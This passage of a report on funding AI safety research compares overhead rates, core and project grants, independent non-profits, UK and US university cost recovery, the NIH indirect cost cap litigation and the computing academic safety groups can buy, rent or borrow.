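| Project grant, 10% overhead | $909,000 | $91,000 | The centre proposes it and the donor approves it |
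| Project grant, 40% overhead | $714,000 | $286,000 | The centre proposes it and the donor approves it |
| Core funding for the centre, 10% overhead | $909,000 | $91,000 | The centre |
| Core funding for the centre, 40% overhead | $714,000 | $286,000 | The centre |

If the funder pays a higher overhead rate but keeps the total the same, the centre loses $195,000, enough to employ a postdoctoral researcher on $90,000 a year for about two years. The university may spend its extra income on things the centre badly needs, such as a faster contract office, but it has no obligation to keep that researcher when her grant ends. Core funding lets the centre keep her, but with overhead at 10 per cent, the university is still short of money to cover it.

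Universities UK wants the government to protect the QR grant so that institutions have "the stability and flexibility to make long-term plans". Those plans are the university's, and they may not include AI safety. A donor who is persuaded by this argument and pays more overhead could improve the university's finances while the safety centre still depends on its next project grant.

### Fund research outside universities

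Founders of AI safety organisations tend to see a shortage of places to work. Hobbhahn wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) shortly after starting the non-profit Apollo Research, and he says the piece is biased. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable candidates as posts, based on his own hiring round and on the people he saw other organisations and training programmes reject.

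Hobbhahn's argument about time compares alignment research with two large American projects. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000, while he estimated that there were 100 to 500 full-time alignment researchers. If alignment is as hard as those projects, the field needs to grow by a factor of about 1,000. He expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, which he thought existing organisations could not manage. The comparison is loose, because most of the people on those projects were not researchers, but the case for growth does not depend on the exact figure.

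He also thought little would be lost if a new organisation closed, because its staff could take their skills to another one, and many of them would have had no job in the field without it. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, including salary, computing and an office. At the top of that range, a group of five would cost $1.5 million.

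This argument supports creating more jobs, some of which a university could provide. A donor who prefers independent organisations needs a reason to think they work better. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support" the training of the most advanced models, which takes more than 100,000 processors and a team of expensive engineers. Safety non-profits can't afford that either. In 2023 Hobbhahn thought an organisation with less than about $50 million probably could not train a model near the frontier. Coefficient Giving recommended $28.7 million for FAR.AI, to cover three years.

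Speed is a better reason, though it doesn't apply to publishing. Hobbhahn complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. But academics in machine learning also put their papers online before review, so researchers can publish quickly from either kind of institution.

University staff have to follow their university's procedures for hiring and spending. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that gives university groups administrative help, exists partly for this reason. Its work includes hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying foreign contractors and covering monthly software subscriptions (sawyer, 2022, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*). In anonymous feedback that BERI published, one collaborator praised its help with processes that were otherwise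 "incredibly painful or impossible". People who choose to work with BERI are likely to be unusually frustrated with their universities, but the examples are ordinary tasks that any research group might face.

Adam Marblestone makes a similar case for science in general. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes "focused research organisations", non-profits that each have one fixed mission, such as building a tool or data set for other scientists. This structure would suit a team that builds software for testing AI models. It is less suited to open-ended research, because the team may not know at the start what it is trying to produce.

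A donor who funds a non-profit instead gives up the saving that makes university projects attractive. If a university already pays a professor's salary, a grant for one postdoctoral researcher also buys some of the professor's time. At a non-profit, donors also have to pay for the senior researcher, rent and accounting.

The donor also loses some protection against error. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that AI safety researchers escaped academia's slowness but gave up its outside scrutiny and much of the trust the public places in scientists. Many of them share the same few donors, live in the same few cities and know each other socially, so a mistaken idea can spread with little resistance. An organization outside a university may also change its purpose. Hobbhahn mentions that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving,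 and then became one of the main companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

The case for leaving universities depends most on the premise that their delays and rules hold researchers back more than the universities' training, reputation and shared facilities help them. Its supporters also have to show that independent organisations are quick because they are independent. Some may be quick only because they are young and have generous donors, and those would slow down as they grew.

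### Where the views part

Supporters of the three policies disagree about who bears the overhead that a donor leaves unpaid. Low overhead looks efficient if the university has spare room and money to cover the difference. Azoulay told Statecraft that MIT researchers need the provost's permission to accept a low-overhead grant, and that the provost can cover the shortfall from a special fund, presumably drawn from the endowment. Many universities have no large endowment. If they take the money from teaching or from other researchers, the donor's extra research partly displaces other people's work. Heritage, which worries about the taxpayer, and Universities UK, which worries about the university, would agree on this.

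They also disagree about whether a group can buy shared resources project by project. Foundations already let researchers charge some shared items directly to a grant, such as part of the time on an expensive microscope, and Azoulay calls this getting overhead "through the back door". Gross suggests that federal grants could cover more shared items this way. If groups can pay for engineers and computing clusters like this, donors have less need to provide core funding. The method works best for a large group with overlapping grants and worst for a new group with a single grant.

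A third dispute is whether the form of funding changes the science. Supporters of core funding expect researchers with secure money to take on slower and less fashionable questions, while supporters of project grants expect competition to eliminate weak ideas. The donor may matter more than the form. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he is right, a few people can steer a field toward their own tastes through general gifts as easily as through project grants.

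Finally, they disagree about whether a host university helps or obstructs. Supporters of independent organisations can point to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024 after years of friction with its faculty. The groups that work with BERI have also had trouble with their universities, but they stayed and found ways around slow university processes. For example, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so that the centre would not have to wait for the university to hire them.

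## Who pays the overhead that a grant leaves out

A grant with low overhead costs a university money if the project adds more to its bills than the funder pays. The simplest estimate of the loss compares the funder's payment with what the federal government would have paid for the same work. But that comparison relies on the average cost of research across a campus, and one more project may cost much less than the average.

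### The gap on a $1 million project

The University of California, Irvine has a negotiated overhead rate of 57 per cent, according to Warner (2026), a director in its research office. If a safety group there had a project with $1 million of direct costs, a federal agency paying the negotiated rate would give the university $570,000 in overhead. A foundation that pays 10 per cent would give it $100,000, which is $470,000 less.

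The gap is usually smaller than that, because the federal rate does not apply to every cost. If $300,000 of the direct costs are exempt, the agency pays 57 per cent of the other $700,000, or $399,000. The foundation still pays $100,000, since its limit applies to all direct costs, and the gap falls to $299,000. In general:

gap = 57% × (direct costs − exempt costs) − 10% × direct costs

The gap closes when about 82 per cent of the budget is exempt, and only a project that spent nearly all its money on servers would come near that. At an effective rate of 42 per cent, the average that Azoulay and colleagues found on NIH grants, the university would receive $320,000 less from the foundation.

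Federal grants pay overhead on a doctoral student's wages but not on her tuition or on equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) does not list cloud computing among the exemptions, so a cloud provider's bill presumably attracts overhead like any other purchased service. A university could argue that rented processors fall under the exemption for rent, and some universities may have their own rules, so a group should ask its research office before writing a budget.

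The federal overhead on the project is therefore $399,000 if the AI research group spends $300,000 on its own servers, and $570,000 if it spends the same amount on cloud computing. Oddly, the university receives $171,000 more for the option that needs no machine room, electricity or cooling on campus. The foundation pays $100,000 in both cases, so a university bound by a 10 per cent limit should prefer the cloud.

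### What one more project costs

A negotiated rate can overstate the cost of an extra project, partly because the university would heat its buildings anyway. The rate also averages across expensive and cheap research. *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists computing clusters, clean rooms, hazardous waste management and advanced imaging among the shared costs that overhead pays for. A group that tests language models may need the computing cluster but has no use for the rest.

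Harvard's rates give a rough idea of how much of the average is for buildings. The university's *FAS and SEAS Policy on Assessments and Indirect Costs*, which covers its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school, sets a rate for companies and foreign governments of at least 68.5 per cent on research done on campus and 26 per cent on research done elsewhere. The 42.5-point difference presumably pays mostly for space and equipment on campus.

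If a computational project needs a third as much of those facilities as the average project of its size, its share of the overhead would be about 40 per cent of direct costs (26 points for administration and 14 for facilities). On $1 million of direct costs, that is $400,000, still four times what the foundation pays towards overhead.

The administrative part is also an average. The contract office does not do ten times as much work on a $1 million grant as on a $100,000 one, and a foundation may ask for fewer reports than a federal agency does. The extra cost of a computational project could therefore be well below 26 per cent. Published rates cannot show how far below, and for a particular AI safety grant the figure could be above or below 10 per cent.

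Even when a grant leaves out overhead, somebody has to pay for the building. Azoulay and colleagues point out that overhead also affects decisions universities make years ahead. A university may build a machine room if it expects future grants to help pay for it. If it expects every funder to pay only for electricity, it has much less reason to build, and later projects will have no cheap place to run their machines.

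The early history of the NIH suggests that a low overhead rate stops working when a grant programme grows large. In the 1940s the agency regarded its grants as help for projects that scientists had devised themselves, so it did not try to cover the full cost. It paid a flat 8 per cent for overhead, which was easy to administer. The Navy's research office, which was buying research for its own use, aimed to cover universities' costs exactly. Then the NIH programme grew far beyond expectations. In 1951 an administrator at the University of Minnesota wrote to the agency that the unpaid costs were drawing money away from teaching and infrastructure. In an internal memo of 1954, an NIH employee called the limit a "hindrance to the full development of research activities in this country". The administrator had an interest in higher payments, but the NIH would have to make them.

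At most universities, AI safety donors are paying for a small addition to what is already there, as the NIH was in the 1940s. A department can usually find a desk for one more postdoctoral researcher, but if a donor's grants build up a centre of 40, the university has to rent or refurbish a floor for it. The extra cost per researcher then jumps towards the average or above it. A 10 per cent limit on overhead is therefore easier to defend for scattered grants than for a large new centre, although funders apply it to both.

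### The shortfall in England and Northern Ireland

British universities report what their research costs and what each type of sponsor pays, so the shortfall there is easier to see. *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, gives totals for 128 institutions in England and Northern Ireland. Their research had a full economic cost of £16,433 million and brought in £10,944 million, or 66.6 per cent of that cost. The income includes £2,102 million of quality-related (QR) funding and the equivalent grant in Northern Ireland. The table leaves out QR because it does not belong to any one sponsor.

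| Who the research was for | Full economic cost (£m) | Income (£m) | Shortfall (£m) | Cost recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research councils | 3,644 | 2,544 | 1,100 | 69.8% |
| Other government departments | 1,955 | 1,531 | 425 | 78.3% |
| European Union | 536 | 299 | 238 | 55.7% |
| UK charities | 2,107 | 1,175 | 932 | 55.8% |
| Industry, including overseas charities | 1,780 | 1,362 | 418 | 76.5% |
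| Training of postgraduate research students | 3,151 | 1,392 | 1,759 | 44.2% |
| Universities' own research | 3,260 | 541 | 2,719 | 16.6% |
| Total before QR | 16,433 | 8,842 | 7,591 | 53.8% |

QR covered 28 per cent of the £7,591 million shortfall, leaving universities to find £5,489 million elsewhere. Their largest surplus, £3,570 million, came from teaching that the state does not fund, mainly of overseas students. That surplus grew in 2024–25, but the number of overseas students on taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7 per cent that year. A safety group in London may therefore depend on its university recruiting master's students in subjects unrelated to AI.

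The five types of outside sponsor account for £3,113 million of the shortfall, or 41 per cent. More than a third, £2,719 million, is on research that universities chose to pay for themselves, and another £1,759 million is on training research students. If universities had used QR only to top up sponsors' projects, it would have covered about two-thirds of the sponsors' part of the shortfall, but they would have had no QR left for their own research.

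The cost figures also include a margin for future investment, which makes up 7.3 per cent of full economic cost across all of the universities' activities. If the proportion is the same for research, about £1.2 billion of its cost is margin rather than money already spent. But research income includes £521 million of donations, endowments and capital grants that universities record in full in the year they arrive, even if they spend the money much later. Without that income, recovery would have been 63 per cent.

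The share of research costs that universities recover has fallen well below its 2010–11 peak of 77.8 per cent. It rose by 0.8 percentage points in 2024–25, but the Office for Students estimates that a new method of allocating the margin added 0.6 points, so little of the rise reflects better payment. Recovery also varies widely between institutions. The median UK university recovered only 58.6 per cent of its research costs, which suggests that a few large universities with better-paying sponsors raise the overall figure.

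Research councils usually pay 80 per cent of full economic cost, yet universities recovered only 69.8 per cent on research-council work. This is probably partly because projects cost more than applicants estimated and partly because some universities had promised contributions of their own. UKRI stopped asking for those contributions by default in autumn 2025, after the year these figures cover, so recovery rates may improve in the next few returns.

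Universities recover much less of the cost of research funded by UK charities, at 55.8 per cent. If they spent all £219 million of the QR they receive for charity research on those projects, recovery would be about 66 per cent, still slightly below the rate for research council projects.

### Where American grants appear in British accounts

The Office for Students counts an American foundation's grant to a British university under "industry", not under UK charities. That category also includes British and foreign companies, other overseas charities, charities based in the EU and all other sources. Its 76.5 per cent recovery rate therefore covers both foundations that limit overhead and companies that may pay the full price.

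The industry row could average 76.5 per cent even if the foundations in it paid a much smaller share of their projects' costs. In the earlier example of a British postdoctoral post, a grant with Coefficient Giving's limit covered at most 60 per cent of the full cost. If foundations on those terms accounted for a fifth of the costs in the row, the other sponsors would need to cover about 81 per cent to produce that average. The published table would not show this difference, so readers cannot use it to work out how much British universities recover on American philanthropic grants.

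UK AISI's grants presumably belong with those of other government departments, on which universities recover 78.3 per cent of their costs. For the same postdoctoral post, the recovery rate was 65 per cent under the Alignment Project's simple option, which sets overhead at 20 per cent of labour costs. A university that chooses this option may therefore recover less than it usually does on government grants.

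It is also unclear whether an American grant earns a university any of the charity element of QR. The cost data list overseas charities separately, which is a reason for doubt, but universities use those categories to report costs, and the data do not include the rules for distributing QR. The £219 million works out at about 19 pence for every pound that UK charities paid for research. If a £1 million grant from an American foundation qualified at that ratio, the university would receive some £190,000 in later years, nearly twice the overhead that a 10 per cent limit allows. If the grant did not qualify, the university would get nothing beyond the general block grant. A British group should check with its finance office before it assures a donor that public money will make up the difference.

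### How universities recover a shortfall

Harvard has responded to low overhead rates by piloting a minimum. Since November 2025, its arts and sciences faculty and engineering school have required at least 15 per cent on awards from foundations and other non-profits. The minimum applies to every budget item except capital equipment. If a funder offers more, Harvard takes the higher rate.

If the funder's limit is below 15 per cent, the professor who leads the project has to make up the difference before Harvard will accept the money. Harvard FAS allows four ways of doing it:

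- The professor can charge part of their academic-year salary to the grant, if Harvard would otherwise have paid that salary from central funds.
- The budget can include costs that the university normally covers centrally, such as administrative staff, office supplies or rent, as long as they support the project and the funder allows them.
- The professor can pay from any unrestricted money they hold.
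- If none of these works, the professor can ask for a waiver. In the arts and sciences faculty, the dean's office has to authorise any waiver above $50,000.

On the same $1 million project, with no capital equipment in the budget, a foundation that pays 10 per cent overhead contributes $100,000. Harvard's minimum is $150,000, so the professor has to find the other $50,000. If she charges $50,000 of her salary to the grant and the foundation does not enlarge it, the group has $950,000 left for the research it had planned. Harvard saves that $50,000 in salary and can spend it on the building.

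Harvard's minimum doesn't apply to capital equipment. If $300,000 of the budget is for servers, the minimum applies to the other $700,000 and comes to $105,000. The foundation's 10 per cent still applies to the whole budget, so the shortfall is only $5,000. Once capital equipment makes up a third of the direct costs, the foundation's 10 per cent covers Harvard's minimum in full.

The remedies differ in who bears the cost. The first two shift it to the donor, who pays for shared costs under another name, or to the project, which has less to spend. The second may fail with funders that class office rent as overhead, as UK AISI does. A waiver leaves the cost with the university. The third remedy should most worry anyone who wants groups to choose their own questions. A professor's unrestricted money is often the closest thing a group has to core funding, and the rule encourages her to spend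 it on overhead. A new professor may have no such money, while an established one may have enough to do this several times.

Harvard makes exceptions and accepts a lower overhead rate on postdoctoral fellowships, student support and awards that a funder reserves for early-career staff. To qualify for the early-career exception, the lead researcher must be untenured and within ten years of a PhD. A grant from an AI safety call open to everyone does not qualify, even if a first-year assistant professor wins it. A professor's grant also does not count as student support just because it pays a student's tuition.

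The minimum also applies to gifts, including core funding. A donor who gives a Harvard centre $1 million to spend as it likes should expect the university to charge 15 per cent on what the centre spends. The centre would have about $870,000 to spend, and the university would get about $130,000, or a little less if some of the money went directly to students. Harvard refuses gifts that prohibit the charge.

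These rules show what Harvard will accept, not what a project costs it. Harvard asks companies for 68.5 per cent but accepts a minimum of 15 per cent from foundations, perhaps because an extra project costs it much less than the average, or because it values the research enough to subsidise it. If Harvardthought every foundation grant below the full rate was a bad bargain, it would have set a much higher minimum.

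Irvine also distinguishes between companies and foundations. Warner told colleagues in 2026 to budget the full 57 per cent in applications to a Google.org call on AI for science, because Google, a for-profit company, expected to issue the awards itself. The overhead a university asks for can depend as much on who signs the agreement as on the work. In joint calls that pool company and foundation money, two groups doing similar research could leave their universities with very different sums.

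The same call shows that universities have some bargaining power. In early April, Warner wrote that University of California campuses could not apply because applicants had to accept terms on indemnities, warranties and legal rights that Google called non-negotiable. The university joined others across the country in objecting, and Google changed the terms before a new deadline of 1 May. Universities might have less success with a foundation's overhead limit, because a higher rate costs the funder money on every grant, while changing legal terms may cost it nothing.

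### The 15 per cent cap in court

The federal government has twice cited foundations' low overhead rates as a reason to pay less itself. In 2017 the first Trump administration proposed capping the NIH's overhead payments at 10 per cent, partly to bring them "more in line with the reimbursement rate used by private foundations", according to a later court ruling quoted in Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants*. Congress refused and added a clause to the next spending law that stopped the NIH from changing how it pays overhead. It has renewed the clause every year since.

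The second attempt came on 7 February 2025, when the NIH announced a 15 per cent overhead rate for new and existing grants, to take effect the next working day. WTOP News' *NIH Cuts to University Research Funding* (2025) reports that the agency put its average rate at around 28 per cent. That is close to overhead's share of total awards, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $9.5 billion out of $34 billion in 2025. As a percentage of direct costs, overhead was about 39 per cent, so the cut was deeper than a fall from 28 to 15 per cent suggests.

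At the average effective rate of 42 per cent, a university receives $142 for every $100 of direct costs. At 15 per cent it would receive $115, or 19 per cent less. Azoulay and colleagues projected that at least a dozen institutions would each lose more than $100 million a year. These figures assume that the 15 per cent rate would apply to all direct costs. If it applied only to the smaller federal base, the average loss would be roughly 22 per cent.

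The Association of American Universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges disputed the comparison with foundations because foundations and federal agencies divide direct and indirect costs differently. A foundation that pays 15 per cent for overhead may also pay directly for items that a federal grant treats as overhead. Harvard's rules for recovering a shortfall are one example. This difference in accounting does not close the gap, however. On the $1 million project at Irvine, a foundation paying 10 per cent would have to accept about $272,000 of shared costs in the direct budget, and pay its 10 per cent on those too, to match a federal grant with $300,000 of exemptions.

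Twenty-two states sued, as did medical associations and universities. A federal judge in Massachusetts, Angel Kelley, paused the policy and then blocked it permanently on 4 April 2025. The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced their own caps, and courts blocked those too.

On 5 January 2026 the federal appeals court in Boston unanimously upheld the ruling against the NIH, as Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal* reports. The judges found that the cap violated both the clause that Congress had been renewing since the first attempt and the health department's own regulations, under which the NIH pays according to documented costs. The regulations would still bar the cap if Congress let the clause lapse, although the department could try to rewrite them.

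The administration let the deadline for an appeal to the Supreme Court pass in April. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports in *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* that it also dropped its appeals over the other three caps. Because negotiated rates never changed, universities' forecasts of layoffs and closed laboratories remain untested, and the episode provides no evidence of what they would have cut first.

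### What Congress has done since

Congress extended the protection beyond the NIH in its spending laws for the 2026 fiscal year. The laws require the NSF and the departments of Energy and Defense to keep using negotiated rates as they did in 2024, according to the texts in *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities. In the laws' explanatory statements, Congress also asked agencies to discuss alternatives, such as the FAIR model that university associations had proposed.

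Those laws covered spending until 30 September 2026. Congress had not agreed on a budget for the following year by then, but *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that the stopgap law that blocks the White House budget office's new grant rules until 11 December also continued funding at the same levels. Earlier stopgap laws carried the NIH clause forward, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so this one probably did too. For defence grants, a separate law also forbids the Secretary of Defense to change universities' rates until the department has worked out an alternative with them, and that ban has no fixed end date.

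The proposed grant rules would not change overhead rates or the negotiations that set them, but could still reduce what universities receive. Zhang (2026) reports in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* that officials would favour institutions with lower rates when applications were otherwise equal. A university with a 57 per cent rate might lose a grant to one with a 40 per cent rate, and so receive no overhead from it. Universities would also need an agency's approval before charging for journal subscriptions, memberships and publication.

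For the 2027 financial year, the administration again asked Congress to allow a 15 per cent cap at the NIH and to end the clause that prevents it. Neither chamber seems willing to agree. House committees approved bills that repeat the protection for the NSF and the Department of Energy, and the House health bill rejects the administration's plan for the NIH, according to the *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, a group of social science associations. The Senate's bills came out in November, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, reads them as also keeping the 2024 negotiated rates (*Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

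The rates are thus better protected than the rest of the system. The House committee rejected an amendment that would have blocked the new grant rules, and the Senate bills do not appear to extend the present ban on them, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). If Congress passed the Senate's bills as they stand, a university could keep its 57 per cent rate, but that rate could still count against it when it applied for a grant.

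By 30 November, none of the 12 spending bills for 2027 had become law and members of Congress were discussing another stopgap, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House's spending committee, insists that any final agreement must block the grant rules, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) by Akin, a law firm that follows the negotiations.

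## Computing, engineers and lasting posts

A grant that pays its overhead in full may still not cover everything research needs, the usual examples being computing, research engineers and permanent academic posts. Project money can buy most of the computing that academic safety research uses, but it is much less useful for keeping engineers and can hardly create permanent posts.

### What computing academics can use

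For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers at universities in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for an experiment. They shared the survey by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and 50 people at 35 institutions replied, most of them doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models) for days at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. Several complained of long waits, including one who reported waits of up to two or three days for a GPU.

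The survey's fifty self-selected respondents are a weak basis for generalising, and people short of hardware had the most reason to answer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cited its figures in November 2026. Larger samples give similar numbers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight.

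Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three conferences on language AI. Of the papers from 2025 that reported how many GPUs they used, only 11.7 per cent used nine or more. However, the chips have improved, so four GPUs now do much more than they did in 2020. The median computing power that papers reported rose almost 14-fold between 2020 and 2025.

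These studies include company researchers and probably undercount hardware. Only one in six papers in Hao and colleagues' data gave a number of GPUs. Where they could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46 per cent of authors had used more than the paper reported. Published papers also leave out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of a machine.

An earlier survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the main evidence that hardware is not the worst shortage. More of the roughly 400 AI researchers surveyed named talent than computing as a limit on the projects they took on. According to a summary on AIhub, academics paid less for computing than people in industry but did not report using significantly less, and heavy users worried about it most. Researchers may feel no constraint because they choose questions that fit their machines. But Chen and colleagues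 also found that ten times the computing power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. This gives donors little reason to think that universities must match companies' hardware to do influential work, although citations are a poor measure of a paper's contribution to safety.

### What safety experiments need

Theoretical work, such as the learning theory that the Alignment Project funds, needs hardly any computing. A study of how finished models answer questions needs little computing on campus, because the company that owns a model can run it and charge for each answer. *HelpBench* (2026) used 40,500 responses to test the advice that language models give on privacy, safety and security, and the statistical analysis took minimal resources. If each response ran to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and cost $15 per million tokens, the whole set would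 cost about $600. If AI agents working on long tasks used a million tokens per run, the same number of runs would cost about $600,000.

Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to train it further or study its internal workings. In practice they use models with public weights. The experiments for *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, ran on two H100 GPUs. These would cost about $60,000 at the prices Khandelwal and colleagues used.

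At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory and fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model with a trillion weights, the size of some of the largest public models, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and needs 25 GPUs, or at least four linked servers with the usual eight GPUs each. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of respondents had no way to run a job across several servers. Compressing the trillion-weight model to half a byte per weight would reduce the requirement to seven GPUs, but the compressed model may behave slightly differently from the original, which complicates safety testing.

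Training a model from scratch is the most demanding option. A safety group might do it to learn whether a harmful tendency comes from the training data. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for the open Pythia models, looked for the fastest settings and worked out how long a full run would take on A100 GPUs, which are older than the H100.

| Size of model | Days on four A100 GPUs | Days on eight A100 GPUs |
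|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 |

An academic with four GPUs for a few weeks could train the one-billion-parameter model once. But most experiments compare at least two versions, and two runs of the 2.8-billion-parameter model would occupy eight GPUs for ten weeks.

Some questions concern abilities that only the most capable models have, such as whether a model can deceive an expert who is checking its work. No grant in this field would pay to train such a model, and academics can study closed models only as far as their owners allow.

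### Buying, renting and borrowing

An ordinary project grant can pay for a typical experiment. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days. A project that ran four GPUs continuously for that long would use about 11,800 GPU-hours. Khandelwal and colleagues priced an eight-GPU server from Amazon at about $650,000 for five years, or $1.86 per GPU-hour, so the computing would cost about $22,000. Short rentals cost more, but even at twice the price, the bill would be about half the $90,000 annual cost of a postdoctoral researcher in the earlier example.

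A group that computes all the time would spend less by buying a server. The same server cost less than $200,000, but the owner must also pay for electricity and maintenance. If it draws six kilowatts at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and takes a tenth of the time of a systems administrator who costs $150,000 a year, running it for five years adds about $107,000. The total would then be about $307,000, or 47 per cent of the rent. A group that needed the server less than about half the time would spend less by renting, if it could rent by the hour at the same price. Many groups may be in that position, since *Sharing GPUs and Programmable Switches in a Federated Testbed with SHARY* (2025) describes how GPUs that small teams buy for themselves often sit idle between bursts of work.

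On the same assumptions, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 22 months. A one-year grant is therefore too short to justify the purchase. A three-year grant is long enough, but when it ends the university has a machine with two years of use left and nobody paid to maintain it. Some funders make the choice for their grantees. The Alignment Project banned long-term capital spending, so its grantees had to rent, borrow or use what they had.

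Public schemes provide free computing. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and combines machines at publicly funded centres with services from private companies. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. Researchers at American universities and non-profits can apply if their work involves AI, and the scheme's priorities include AI interpretability, security and trust.

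*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application process. An applicant writes a proposal of under three pages, two or more reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round, and a committee matches successful proposals to machines. Applicants hear within three months, spend one to three weeks getting set up and must use their allocation within 12 months. Start-up applications take two weeks to review, and successful applicants get up to three months on a single system. The publicly funded machines on offer in January 2026 included about 1,360 H100-generation GPUs, though researchers in every field share them.

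This timetable fits badly with a short grant. A group that applied on the first day of a six-month project might wait almost four months for machine time. It could apply sooner, but Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to submit only when they are ready to start, and a group may have no staff until its grant begins.

Britain has its own AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations that run or oversee British research computing. They concluded that manual review of applications limits the system's growth more than hardware does. Two of the services, including one for theoretical physics and cosmology, take months to go from call to award, and operators described reviews that took 60 to 100 hours of staff time. AI researchers may not wait as long, because those two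 services mainly serve other fields.

Philanthropic funders also provide computing. The Center for AI Safety has given safety researchers free time on its cluster. Schmidt Sciences lets applicants request either money for computing or access to its machines, subject to availability. It also offers credits for commercial models. UK AISI advertised that the Amazon computing in the Alignment Project would support experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

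A group given free machine time still needs someone to adapt its code to an unfamiliar system, move the data, estimate how many hours the work will take and write progress reports. NAIRR applicants can ask the host's staff for help, but they must store their data and software elsewhere once the allocation ends. The American government budgets for coordination separately from hardware. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR's portal, training and user support, and ruled out spending that money on the machines researchers use.

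### How far a group can rely on other people's machines

If groups can rent GPUs by the hour or borrow them free, a donor has little reason to buy a safety centre its own cluster. The sums above support this for most projects. Universities also do not always keep their equipment up to date. In the ARMA survey that Universities UK published, 36 per cent of institutions had paused capital investment in research, and 16 per cent were keeping outdated equipment for longer or not replacing it.

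A safety group that uses a university cluster has to queue unless it controls the cluster. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers ten days on one cluster, when 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. Chemistry and chemical and biological engineering reserved 61 per cent of the GPU time and computer science reserved 4.9 per cent, so a safety group there would wait mostly behind users from those first two fields. Commercial clouds are quicker while they have capacity, but even Nvidia, which designs the chips, runs short. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research team there, told Fortune (2026) that his staff's main complaint was wanting more GPUs.

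Free schemes can also change while a project is running. NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), and NSF announced the centre that will make it permanent only in September. In the meantime, Dahan and colleagues listed the Amazon, Google and Nvidia clouds as "on pause", although Microsoft's was still available. NSF will review the new centre's performance after two years. Its award for ACCESS, an older programme that allocates time on some of the same machines, ends in 2027. NAIRR has continued past its first end date, so a doctoral student who relies on it should probably worry more about gaps than about losing it altogether.

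Dependence on AI companies is harder to avoid. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten schemes that give academics access to AI models or computing, six of them run by AI companies. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last. The paper also followed a free 25-seat workspace that a company had awarded to Lavinda's own team. University policy required a review even of free tools, and 18 days after requesting one, the team had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case and the wait was short, but a two-week delay matters on a four-month grant.

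At AI companies, safety research competes with capability research and customer services for computing, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), and a company short of chips might cut outside researchers' computing credits first. It might also retire the version of a model that a group was studying, and then nobody could repeat the experiment. A researcher who needs a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

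A campus cluster would not solve these problems for closed models, because the company would still hold the weights. It would help with open models, which a group can keep unchanged for as long as it has hardware to run them. Most safety groups could therefore manage with a few GPUs of their own for everyday work, and rent or borrow the rest. A project grant can pay for both. A group that studies the largest open models, or trains many models from scratch, has a better case for long-term funding.

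### Research engineers

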